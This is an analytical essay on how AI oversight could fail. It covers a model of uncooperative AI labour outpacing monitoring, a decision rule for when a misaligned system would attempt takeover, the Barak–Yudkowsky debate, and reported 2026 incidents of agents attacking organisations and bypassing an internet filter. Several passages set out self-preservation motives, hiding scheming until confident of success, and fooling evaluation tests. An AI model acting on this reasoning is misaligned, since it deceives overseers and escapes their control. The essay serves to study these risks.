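Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, H the amount of human labour relative to AI labour, ℓ the leakage rate, r the rate at which uncooperative labour reproduces relative to cooperative labour, and f the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. The flow of new uncooperative labour is then proportional to

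(1 − f) × (ℓ(1 − u + H) + ru).

The share u moves towards this flow's share of all new production. EleutherAI starts with u at 5%, H at 5, ℓ at 6.2% and r at 1. Monitoring covers half of all misbehaviour, and developers have fixed about 56% of what it covers, so f, the fraction of all misbehaviour that has been fixed, is about 28%. At these values, leakage supplies about 88% of new uncooperative labour before repairs, and propagation supplies the other 12%.

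AI labour then grows while human labour stays fixed, so H shrinks towards zero. With the other values unchanged, u eventually settles near 25%, two and a half times the level that EleutherAI treats as high risk. By then, about 84% of new uncooperative labour comes from propagation, whereas at first most of it came from accidents.

Evasion accounts for much of the rise. If developers could keep f at 28%, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16% under the same equations. But as the uncooperative pool grows, evasion increases and less cooperative labour is available for monitoring, so f eventually falls to about 19% and the uncooperative share reaches 25%.

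### What changes the outcome

EleutherAI varied the main parameters one at a time.

| Change from the central values | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Leakage from AI labour about half as high | Below 10% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces less than 0.7 times as well as cooperative labour | Below 10% |
| About three times as much monitoring | Below 10% |
| Repairs about six times as fast | Below 10% |
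| Repairs somewhat slower | Full takeover |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour passes itself on | About 1.5% |

Even extremely fast repair leaves the uncooperative share at about 8%, because developers can fix only what monitoring has found. The initial uncooperative share, the leakage from human labour and people's skill at monitoring hardly affect the long-run result, because human labour becomes a negligible part of total labour.

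EleutherAI also ran the model with many random combinations of parameters, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of them. When leakage and propagation fluctuated over time, the share stayed below 10% in 20% to 29% of combinations, depending on how large and extreme the fluctuations were. A temporary run of bad luck for the cooperative side may be impossible to reverse, while good luck adds little lasting safety.

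### Smooth paths and a hidden threshold

Failure in this model is usually gradual, and there is no single handover at which people either keep or lose control. AI labour matches human labour after about a year, and nothing special happens at that point. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after parity and 20% more than five years after parity.

Other parameters give faster failures. Among the random runs that ended above 20%, half crossed that line within about 1.4 years of parity, and a quarter within five months. The slowest quarter took more than three years. The fastest of these failures, though smooth, would be sudden compared with the time governments take to respond.

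The main exception is a jump in leakage. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development, describes one AI generation that partly tries to keep its successor aligned and a next generation that works against its developers. EleutherAI models this as leakage rising to 90% when AI labour is ten times human labour. The uncooperative share is about 25% at that point and close to 100% by the time AI labour has grown another tenfold. Holding the share near 10% after such a jump would take a 30-fold improvement in both monitoring and repair. The share rises abruptly because EleutherAI assumes the jump in leakage, and the model includes no cause for it.

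The equations also contain a threshold, or bifurcation, that is hard to see in any single path. At the central values, the uncooperative share can settle at a stable intermediate level only while leakage from AI labour stays below about 8%. Above that, the share eventually approaches 100%. This threshold is within the range of EleutherAI's calibration, which puts leakage between 6.2% and 8.3% depending on how one reads the recent trend in misbehaviour.

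Although the long-run outcome changes abruptly once leakage crosses this threshold, the uncooperative share would approach that outcome extremely slowly. At a leakage rate of 8.3%, AI labour would have to multiply by e (about 2.7) more than 100 times for the share to climb from 30% to 90%. The model is also least reliable at the threshold, because EleutherAI built it for a world in which cooperative labour dominates. EleutherAI sees no meaningful difference between a high stable uncooperative share and full takeover.

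The model measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than by the calendar. If AI labour grows twice as fast, so does everything else, and the shares follow the same path in half the time. The speed of AI progress therefore affects when oversight fails but not whether it does.

This conclusion holds only if repair speeds up as AI progress does. EleutherAI estimates that known kinds of misbehaviour in Anthropic's models halve about every four months, while AI labour doubles about every five months. If misbehaviour still took four months to halve but AI labour doubled every two and a half months, the repair rate per doubling would be half as high, and the equations would no longer have a stable intermediate share. Faster progress would then turn a partial failure into a complete one. Repairs that need human decisions, new laws or slow experiments could well fail to speed up enough to prevent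 this.

### How far to trust the numbers

EleutherAI presents the model as a proof of concept, not a forecast, and says that better evidence could easily show that several important parameters are wrong. The model starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5%, a rough average of the rates in OpenAI's reports of deception in real use and Google DeepMind's simulated tests of sabotage. In the simulations, the sabotage rate fell to fractions of a percent when the scenarios became more realistic.

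Estimating actual misbehaviour from observed misbehaviour requires knowing how much the monitors miss. The central figure of 50% comes from artificial tests and from data on how often organisations detect intrusions into their own networks, and the plausible range is 30% to 90%. Combined with the widest estimates of observed misbehaviour, this range means the actual uncooperative share could be anywhere from close to zero to 67%.

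The values for leakage and evasion have even weaker support. EleutherAI estimates leakage by assuming that misbehaviour and repairs are currently in balance, and then assumes that AI labour will leak at the same rate as human labour. It also assumes that uncooperative AI is twice as good at producing evasion as cooperative AI is at producing monitoring, but has no strong reason to choose a factor of two over a factor of ten. People made the final judgements on the parameters, but AI systems gathered most of the evidence.

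The most important assumption may be that all misbehaviour passes itself on to later systems. EleutherAI acknowledges that this is not true today and uses it as a crude way to represent a trend it expects. If only a tenth of misbehaviour passed itself on, the uncooperative share would be only about 1.5%, as the table above shows. Assuming that leakage stays constant could instead understate the uncooperative share, for example if more ambitious goals bring AI systems into conflict with their instructions more often.

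The model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI systems. This has some support, since Anthropic tended to find more when it retested systems with newer audits. But we would expect that result on almost any account in which audits improve. We can't use it to work out whether the uncooperative share would settle at 2% or 25%, or whether it would settle at all.

The model also holds policy fixed, but a company or government that saw misbehaviour rising could move staff and computers from building AI to overseeing it. Whether the misbehaviour they saw would reveal the danger in time is a separate question.

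### Spending more on oversight

Moving resources to oversight helps only as much as oversight can use them. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a race in which AI labour improves both capability and oversight. Each field has one exponent for how much extra labour speeds up progress and another for how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The field's net return is the first exponent minus the second.

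If the net return for capability is positive, capability in this model reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call this an explosion, and in practice it means the model is no longer realistic. Suppose a fixed share of AI labour goes to oversight. As the explosion approaches, the ratio of oversight to capability falls to zero if oversight has the lower net return, and grows without limit if it has the higher one. The size of the share affects the dates but not which outcome occurs. The share determines the final ratio only if the two net returns are equal.

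Oversight can fall behind even if capability does not explode. Li and colleagues give an example in which the share of labour spent on oversight rises with capability, just fast enough to turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth. Capability after t units of time is e^t, but oversight grows only about half as fast because it quickly becomes harder.

| Units of time | Share of AI labour spent on oversight | Oversight divided by capability |
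|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.07 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.01 |

(The last column assumes that the two start equal.) Almost all the labour ends up in oversight, yet oversight keeps falling further behind. In the long run, g is 1 and h is 0.5, so if the unit of time is a year, this is the slow case from the two-curve model. The transition would take 8.8 years if k is 1 and 2.2 years if k is 4. Preventing an explosion can therefore slow the loss of oversight without preventing it.

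The example shows only that this can happen. Li and colleagues chose its exponents for convenience, and nobody knows the real ones for oversight research. They also warn against dismissing a fixed safety budget, which can still delay a crossing and give people more time to act, even if it has no effect on the ratio in the very long run. They assume that this ratio measures whether oversight is adequate.

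### What a widening gap means

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines the gap between capability and control as capability minus the combined ability of developers, governments and safeguards to prevent harm. Warnings about this race often cite a widening gap, but the paper explains that a widening gap alone does not imply a universal threshold. The gap can widen for years and still leave an adequate safety margin, and a constant gap may have been dangerous from the start. Even when a particular set of safeguards has a limit, those safeguards may become less reliable gradually.

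Capability and control also have no common scale, so it may be unclear whether the gap between them is widening. Suppose that, in some shared unit, control rises from 100 to 125 and capability from 50 to 70. Control's lead grows from 50 to 55 units, but the ratio of control to capability falls from 2 to about 1.8. The two-curve model avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that the ratio is the right measure. A single score can also hide a failure in one essential safeguard behind improvements in others.

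*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses a different gap, between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automating the research could widen this gap, or narrow it by, for example, providing better monitoring tools. But a company that can oversee its systems may decide not to, because oversight takes money and time. Oversight could therefore drop suddenly because managers decide to reduce it, even if the capabilities of people and AI systems stay the same.

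Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "control lag" for the delay between a change in AI systems and an adequate response. Suppose oversight always matches the capability of nine months earlier. If capability grows exponentially at a steady rate of 1.5 a year, oversight stays at about a third of current capability. If the rate doubles to 3 a year and the delay stays the same, oversight falls to about a tenth of current capability within nine months. A constant delay therefore does much more harm when progress speeds up, although the harm does not grow while progress is steady.

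Developers can also remove the delay by waiting. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a company can postpone deployment until its safeguards are ready. The race continues only while developers deploy systems they cannot yet adequately oversee.

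## When an AI system's choice to act has a threshold

An AI system strong enough to escape oversight may still follow instructions because it shares people's aims or because it expects resistance to fail. In the second case, its good behaviour depends on a decision that a slight change in the odds of success can reverse.

### The decision rule

Suppose a system's aims conflict with people's, and it can either comply or try to take control. Let C be the value it places on the result of complying, S the value of succeeding and F the value of trying and failing, where S is the highest and F the lowest. "Value" here means only the weight an outcome carries in the system's choices. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected value is pS + (1 − p)F. This is more than C when p is greater than

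p* = (C − F)/(S − F).

If S is 100, C is 60 and F is 0, then p* is 60%. Suppose a system follows this rule, and its p starts at zero and rises by five percentage points a year. The system behaves well for 12 years, and then the chance of a takeover jumps from zero to 60%, even though p is still rising at the same rate.

The threshold depends on the stakes, as these invented examples show.

| What the system expects | S | C | F | p* |
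|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying gives it nearly everything it wants | 100 | 95 | 0 | 95% |
| Complying gives it somewhat more than half | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Its developers will soon replace it | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| They will soon replace it, and failing costs little extra | 100 | 10 | 5 | 5% |

The threshold also affects whether people get a warning shot. A system that knows p exactly makes its first attempt when p reaches p*, so that attempt fails with probability 1 − p*. Nine out of ten first attempts fail at a threshold of 10%, compared with one in twenty at 95%.

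Shulman (2010) compared the same three outcomes in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. The "drives" are tendencies, such as acquiring resources, that would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Shulman argued that they are less threatening in a system that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so, because it has a lower chance of winning and less reason to fight. If reliably safe AI proves infeasible, developers might reduce the danger by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by credibly promising to narrow the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it could seize.

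In the formula, both measures raise C towards S and so push p* towards 100%. This delays an attempt, but also means that an attempt will probably succeed when it comes. The measures therefore work best if people can also keep p below the new threshold. If C reaches S, the system has no reason to act at any p.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of reversal the treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's account, a weak AI system cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, because it understands that cooperation is in its interest. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning. Developers who had seen each gain in intelligence make their systems safer would expect further gains to do the same, and they would be wrong once a system became strong enough to strike.

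Bostrom warned against reading the idea too narrowly. A system might not care about its own survival if it expected its developers to build a successor with similar goals. It could then malfunction on purpose in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would trust the next design too much.

A treacherous turn can also happen without any earlier pretence. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by working well. Later it realises that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor much happier. This discovery raises S but leaves p unchanged. If C is 60, F is 0 and S rises from 60 to 1,000, the threshold falls from 100% to 6%, so a system whose chance of success has been 20% for years would suddenly have reason to act.

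Critics reply that current language models seem to be helpful because their training made them so, not because they are waiting to grow stronger. The decision rule can't settle whether this is right, because it applies only to systems whose aims already conflict with people's and that choose between outcomes with some consistency.

### How self-knowledge could remove the warnings

A system acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Suppose the estimate equals the true p plus a random error that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The system acts when its estimate exceeds p*, which happens with probability

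Φ((p − p*)/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With a threshold of 60%, two systems with different errors behave as follows.

| True chance of success (p) | Probability of acting, s = 20 points | Probability of acting, s = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | Almost zero |
| 40% | 16% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 31% | 2% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 69% | 98% |
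| 80% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

The less accurate system often acts too early, when it will probably fail, and sometimes misses a good opportunity. The more accurate system does neither. Its probability of acting goes from 10% to 90% while p rises by about 13 percentage points, compared with 51 points for the other system. If p rises by ten points a year, the transition takes about 15 months instead of five years. Better self-knowledge can therefore make a threshold sharper even if the system gains no power and keeps the same aims.

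When an AI system estimates its chance of success more accurately, it removes a larger share of the warnings from failed attempts if its threshold is high. Suppose the true chance of success, p, rises by five percentage points with each new model, and each model makes one independent estimate of p and one decision. With a threshold of 60%, the first attempt fails 53% of the time if the error in the estimate is 20 points and 39% of the time if it is five points. With a threshold of 95%, it fails 19% of the time with the larger error and 4% with the smaller one. Reducing the error therefore prevents about a quarter of the failures at the 60% threshold and about four-fifths at the 95% threshold.

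Self-knowledge also makes good behaviour less informative. Suppose observers initially think there is a 50% chance that a system has conflicting aims, that p is 40% and that the threshold is 60%. They then see the system pass up ten independent opportunities. If its error in estimating p is 20 points, the chance that it has conflicting aims falls to about 15%, because a system with such aims would probably have tried by then. If its error is five points, the chance stays at 50%, because at this p a system with conflicting aims behaves just like one without them.

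The calculation assumes that the system is unaware of its own errors. A system that knew its estimates were unreliable might require a higher estimate before acting, which would make early attempts rare even without good self-knowledge. Running many copies of a system would make early attempts more common. With 100,000 copies and an error of five points, there is about a 96% chance that at least one would act when p is 40%, if their errors were independent. Copies of one model are likely to make many of the same errors, so the real effect would be smaller.

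To estimate p accurately, a system must also be able to tell whether an opportunity is real. A developer could stage a false one as a test, but a system with good evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize tests, would ignore it. The findings conflict on whether this ability rises steadily with model size, so we can't tell from them how soon such tests would stop working.

### Barak and Yudkowsky on continuous progress

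The best-known recent argument about whether warnings would come before a loss of control took place online in 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, responded with *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky and others replied in the comments.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides the future into two periods. In the first, AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. In the second, a superintelligence must never try to kill people, because it would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the transition between the two, when the first critical try comes, the central difficulty of alignment.

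Barak thinks this division is too "binary". Capabilities have grown exponentially but continuously, and Barak, like AI Impacts, sees no single point at which AI overtakes people. As AI improves, people who use it also get better at defence and at research on controlling AI. Barak therefore expects many accidents and harmful outcomes before any system combines the intelligence, misalignment and unmonitored power needed to kill everyone, which would give people more than one chance to get alignment right.

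Yudkowsky replied that people can observe a failure and learn from it in the first period, but in the second "failure kills the observer". Methods that work in the first period still need to carry over to the second, even if the transition is continuous. He added that many people mistake this for a claim about sudden progress or a single dominant AI.

Barak answered that researchers can learn from failures short of extinction. Today a failure may mean that someone tricks a system into leaking private data, and there are many steps between that and everyone dying. If dangerous systems are scaled-up versions of current ones, researchers can see which alignment methods keep working as systems grow. Barak pointed to METR's time horizons, which were then roughly quadrupling every year. At that rate, there would be substantial gaps between an AI that matches a top hacker, one that matches a top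 team and one that matches a leading state.

Those gaps have since shortened. At METR's more recent rate, a quadrupling takes about six months. One commenter, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, agrees with Barak that progress will be fairly continuous but expects it to be too fast for the most useful kind of warning, such as catching a system after it has schemed against its developer, taken over the developer's data centre and misbehaved further. If such incidents happened repeatedly before a takeover was possible, the commenter would accept that people had several chances to learn to control systems of that strength.

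Other commenters argue that Barak and Yudkowsky are answering different questions. Yudkowsky claims that methods must carry over to a new situation, and Barak argues that they can. One commenter observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Some differences between settings don't matter, so a gap doesn't show that the risk of failure is high. Another replies that this gap does matter, because a system that could confidently take over has an incentive to turn on people, which a weaker system mostly lacks.

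The decision rule supports the second commenter if the system's aims conflict with people's, because crossing p* then changes the system's best choice even if every measurable ability changes smoothly. If the aims don't conflict, there is no p*, and the system's greater power is a much weaker reason to expect trouble. The disagreement therefore depends first on whether people would notice conflicting aims before they became dangerous.

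### Could a system hide for long enough?

The book's online supplement compares the problem to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. Making him mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test, because the townspeople could still overpower him. Barak replies that AI companies will deploy many generations of Bobs and give each one more responsibility, from an intern's work to a manager's and perhaps eventually a mayor's. The supplement's scenario requires every Bob to hide its intentions perfectly, although none was perfect at anything else, and Barak finds that very unlikely. A model would also have to care only about taking over, identify with future models, and wait for one of them to act.

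A commenter describes how something similar could happen without perfect concealment at every stage. Suppose all scheming systems above capability level X can reliably hide their scheming, and AI systems can take over at a much higher level, Y. If the systems are willing to wait for one another, researchers can catch and study only those below X, but their methods have to work on systems all the way up to Y. If Y is eight times X and capability doubles every six months (invented figures), researchers would have to rely for 18 months on methods they could no longer test against a known schemer.

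Systems just below X would not solve this problem. They are closest to the dangerous ones but hard to detect. Researchers who saw less scheming after new training might not know whether they had removed it or taught the system to hide it better. Systems far below X are easier to catch but may differ from good hiders in important ways. The commenter suggests deliberately creating schemers whose aims conflict with each other's, since these would be more likely to take risks or accept deals.

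Barak agrees that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but thinks that work on current models can give useful insights. It may show, for example, that the problem gets worse with scale and has no good solution. Barak cites OpenAI research that found some tendency towards covert action in existing models. A co-author of that research drew nearly the opposite lesson. The co-author expects observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models gain situational awareness and safety training, which will look like progress whether or not the underlying problem has gone.

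Both predictions could be true at different times. Failures could increase while systems are too weak to hide them, then disappear as systems pass X. Developers could not tell from a count of incidents alone whether a falling rate of misbehaviour was good news, because they had removed its causes, or bad news, because the systems had only passed X.

The argument about gambles concerns systems with a low p*. A commenter who sides with Yudkowsky accepts that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success if it expected stronger systems to replace it. That attempt could be a warning shot, but the commenter thinks a system with a 95% chance would still be in a substantially new situation, and learning to stop a desperate system might not show people how to handle one that is almost sure to win.

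Another commenter gives a numerical example. Suppose a system's chance of success rises by one percentage point a day and it acts at 23%. Everything looks fine for 22 days. A cautious company might trick the system into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18, when its true chance is 18%. The company would have an 82% chance of containing the attempt, and could then study a system that had revealed its aims.

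In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the same commenter lists several problems with this plan. Nobody knows a system's threshold or even whether it has one. If the threshold were 99%, tricking the system into overestimating its chance of success by five points would make it act only once its true chance reached 94%. The company might also be unable to measure the system's estimate. The commenter gives even odds that researchers will learn to read such estimates from a model's internal workings, and expects experts to keep disagreeing about the true chance. Running the experiments would be dangerous. If the company ran five, each with an independent 18% chance of ending in a takeover, it would have only a 37% chance of avoiding one. It also isn't clear which experiments would help, since training might just raise the threshold by a few points.

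Barak objects that the example treats all AI as a single agent and assumes that it wants only to escape and take over. Many copies of a system would face the choice, as would models from several companies. Even if each one calculated correctly, people would probably catch some of those that acted. Only a system that regarded detection as infinitely bad could avoid this risk entirely, and such a system would never try to escape.

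The two sides are closer on the facts that matter for policy than their argument suggests. Barak does not expect AI to be safe by default, and thinks people could see larger and larger failures, explain them away and still end in catastrophe. The difference is that Barak would describe this as having many shots and missing them all. Several commenters reply that people are already missing them, because companies patch individual failures without fixing the underlying problem. Another compares this to a repeated game that people can lose only once, in which success with this year's system doesn't protect them from next year's.

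### What makes the change gradual

The sharp threshold assumes a single patient system with one large goal. When systems differ in their aims, their thresholds differ too, and early failed attempts provide a warning that people have to respond to quickly. Suppose 100 systems have thresholds of 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and all have the same rising chance of success, p. The first five would act by the time p reached 5%, and there is an 86% chance that all five would fail. If all five failed, people would have five warnings while the danger was still small. If people did nothing, another 15 systems would act by the time p reached 20%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 had succeeded would be about 90%.

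Rivalry between a system and its successors also affects when it acts. If its chance of success, p, is rising, complying today also lets the system try later with better odds. But its developers may first replace it with a model that has different aims. Suppose complying has no other value and failure is no worse for the system than replacement. If the system risks losing its opportunity at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still has the opportunity after t years is e^(−λt). The best time to act is then when e^(−λt) × p(t) is greatest, which happens when p's proportional growth rate has fallen to λ.

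If p follows a logistic curve with steepness g, its proportional growth rate is g(1 − p), and the system acts when p reaches 1 − λ/g. With a steepness of 2 per year, p takes 2.2 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

| Average time until the system loses its opportunity | Chance of success at which it acts |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 95% |
| 5 years | 90% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 8 months | 25% |
| 6 months or less | It acts at once, however small the chance |

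AI companies often replace their leading models within a year, so a system that cared only about its own aims might try to take control even if it was unlikely to succeed. This would make visible failures more likely. The protection these failures offer disappears if successive models share the same aims, as in Bostrom's example of a system that doesn't mind being shut down. Each model can then leave the attempt to a stronger successor, and λ falls to the much lower rate at which the whole line of models loses its chance to act. One commenter on Barak's post suggests that a model could pass its goals to the next generation through the training data it writes.

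Impatience has the same effect as the risk of replacement. A system that discounts the future by 50% a year behaves as if λ were higher by about 0.7, the natural logarithm of 2. In the five-year row of the table, this would lower the threshold from 90% to 55%.

Systems may also have partial goals that don't require taking over. Barak notes that AI can do a lot of harm before it takes over the world, for example while running a medium-sized company. Small unauthorised acts also have thresholds. Suppose a system values cheating undetected on a task at 10 units, not cheating at 0, and getting caught at −1. Cheating then has the higher expected value if the chance of getting away with it is above 9%. If getting caught would also ruin a larger plan, so that the system values it at −50, the threshold rises to 83%. The same model might therefore commit many small offences if it had no far-reaching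 ambitions and almost none if it did.

A system might scale its effort to its chance of success, trying a little at 1% and harder at 50%, instead of using a threshold. The commenter who gave the 23% example calls this an "insanely bad strategy" and thinks people might win against AI systems that followed it. Current models may well behave in some such inconsistent way, because nothing in their training requires a single rule for weighing risks. Experiments could test whether training for long and difficult tasks makes their choices more consistent, and so their thresholds sharper.

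### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Between June and September 2026, AI companies and AISI disclosed several cases in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. In one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the others involved hacking or getting round restrictions. Three of Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

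OpenAI's agents probed US government websites in the summer, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

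The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model in simulations before its release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Astra may be more inclined to exceed its instructions, or just better at finishing what it starts. For example, AISI would see roughly these results if both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%.

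These incidents are early, visible failures of the kind Barak predicted. They are consistent with systems that pursue their assigned task, or some other small goal, and give little weight to authorisation or to getting caught. Anthropic's models, for instance, were taking tests of hacking ability, so their fault was attacking the wrong targets. The incidents are not evidence of a plan to take over, because a patient system with such a plan would have good reason to avoid failures that attract investigation and tighter controls.

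The incidents also count against the idea that all highly capable systems already hide their misbehaviour, since people caught these ones. They are much weaker evidence about whether some systems hide it, because a system that succeeded would not appear in any disclosure. They also don't test Yudkowsky's main claim. In every case people could still stop the system afterwards, so nobody learned how it would have behaved if people couldn't stop it.

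In 2025 a commenter asked Barak to name the least worrying event that could lead to a pause in development. The events of 2026 partly answer that question. After these incidents, OpenAI paused training and other work that lets its most capable models use tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Warning shots can therefore change what a company does, even when they are far smaller than a takeover attempt. How much such a pause helps depends on whether the new safeguards remove the tendency to exceed instructions or only the forms of it that people have already seen.

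## Percolation and connected groups of AI systems

OpenAI intended the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to work alone, but they became a group when they found a way to communicate. For simple networks, percolation theory gives the exact number of links that separate systems need before something that starts in one can reach most of the others. Physicists first used the theory to study how fluids seep through porous material.

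### How a network becomes connected

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. Suppose someone starts with many unlinked nodes and repeatedly links two at random. At first this produces only pairs and short chains, which later join into larger clusters. A cluster is a group of nodes that can all reach one another along links. The mean degree, c, is the average number of links per node. While c is below 1, every cluster is tiny compared with the whole network. Once c is above 1, one cluster contains a substantial share of the nodes, and all the others stay small.

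Let S be the share of nodes in the largest cluster. A node is outside this cluster only if none of its links leads into it. In a large random network, the number of links from a node into the cluster follows a Poisson distribution with mean cS, so the chance of having none is e^(−cS). The share of nodes outside the cluster must equal this chance, which gives

S = 1 − e^(−cS).

S = 0 always satisfies the equation, and it is the only solution while c is 1 or less. When c is above 1, a second solution gives the size of the largest cluster.

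| Mean degree (c) | Share of nodes in the largest cluster (S) | Average number of nodes within reach of one node, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 10 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 31,000 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 340,000 |
| 2 | 80% | 635,000 |

The last column shows the average number of nodes something would reach if it started at a random node and spread along every link. Below the threshold, this average is 1/(1 − c). Above it, the starting node is in the largest cluster with probability S and can then reach a share S of the network, so the average is about S² times the number of nodes.

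The large cluster's share of the network, S, grows continuously from zero, although people often say the cluster appears in a jump. S is about 2% at a mean degree, c, of 1.01 and 9% at 1.05. For S to go from 10% to 90%, c has to rise from 1.05 to 2.56, which would take about 15 months if the number of links doubled every year. The average reach changes much faster. At the same rate of growth, c would go from 0.9 to 1.1 in three and a half months, and in that time the average reach in a network of a million nodes would grow about 3,000-fold. Whether percolation counts as abrupt therefore depends on whether one measures the size of the largest cluster or how far a single event spreads.

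The threshold is also less sharp in small networks. The transition spreads over a range of c that is roughly the number of nodes to the power −1/3, or 0.01 for a million nodes and 0.1 for a thousand. With a thousand nodes, raising c from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the average reach only from a little under 10 nodes to a few dozen.

### When two networks depend on each other

A true jump can occur when two networks depend on each other. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of the 2003 blackout in Italy. Power stations shut down, which disabled parts of the communication network that helped control the power grid, and this caused more power stations to fail.

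In their model, every node in one network depends on a partner in the other, and a pair works only if each partner belongs to the largest working cluster of its own network. If both networks are random and have the same mean degree c, the share of working pairs satisfies

S = (1 − e^(−cS))².

For c below about 2.455, the only solution is zero. At that value, a second solution appears at 51%, with none between it and zero. As links fail one by one, the share of working pairs shrinks to about half and then drops abruptly to zero. At that point, each network on its own would still have almost nine-tenths of its nodes in one cluster. The collapse becomes continuous again if few enough nodes depend on the other network.

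Oversight of AI might have this structure if people relied on AI tools to monitor systems and those tools worked only while people maintained them. This is an analogy, since Buldyrev and colleagues built their model for infrastructure.

### A capability as a connected graph

Percolation might also explain how a single model acquires a skill. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by training language models on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall". Both were divided equally among ten classes, and an entity could combine only with properties from its own class. The rules linked each entity to a random 15% of those properties. Each model had to write sentences, unscramble sentences, and write sentences that included given words. It saw new sentences at every step, so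 it could not simply memorise them.

The model learned grammar within about 100 training steps. After about 1,000 steps, its accuracy at matching subjects, verbs and objects suddenly rose from almost zero to perfect. Its accuracy on descriptive properties stayed slightly above 10%, roughly what guessing among ten classes would give, until about 10,000 steps, then began to climb and eventually reached 30% to 35%. Lubana and colleagues calculated that memorizing the pairs it had seen could give at most 20% accuracy, so the model must have inferred some pairs it had not seen.

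They explain this with a graph that links each entity to the properties it appears with in the data. Suppose the data describes a man as tall, a lawyer as tall, and a man as right-handed. A path then leads from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "right-handed", and the model can infer that a lawyer may be right-handed. Few such paths exist while the graph consists of small clusters. Once a large cluster spans a class, the model can treat the class as a whole.

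Percolation theory predicts that a large cluster forms among E entities and K properties when the number of links between them passes about √(E × K). One class in the experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its threshold is about 400 of the 162,000 possible links. As in a random network, the large cluster forms when following links from an entity to its properties, and from those to other entities, leads to one new entity on average. With 400 links, an entity has about 4.5 properties on average and a property has about 0.22 entities, and multiplying these gives about 1.

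Because links accumulate as training continues, Lubana and colleagues predicted that the number of steps before accuracy on descriptive properties takes off would grow with the square root of K, the number of properties. Quadrupling K should therefore double the number of steps. When they varied K and divided the number of steps by its square root, the take-off points lined up, both for accuracy on descriptive properties and for the probability that the model gave to valid ones. As expected, the stages at which the model learned grammar and matched subjects with verbs did not move.

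The theory did not predict when the model would learn to put shuffled sentences in order. For sentences about descriptive properties, the number of steps this took grew with K to the power 1.5, so quadrupling K meant eight times as many steps. When the researchers doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation, but suspect that the skill depends on other things the model learns at the same time. The theory also predicts only how the take-off point shifts, not where it is, because it doesn't specify how many steps the model needs to learn a pair.

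The most abrupt change in the experiment, a leap from almost zero to perfect accuracy, concerned subjects, verbs and objects, which the percolation theory does not cover. The theory covers descriptive properties, for which the accuracy curve bent and accuracy then rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Lubana and colleagues call the transition in their theory "second-order", the physicists' term for a change that is continuous at the threshold. They also report that their results do not depend on the choice of metric, which matters in the dispute over emergent abilities.

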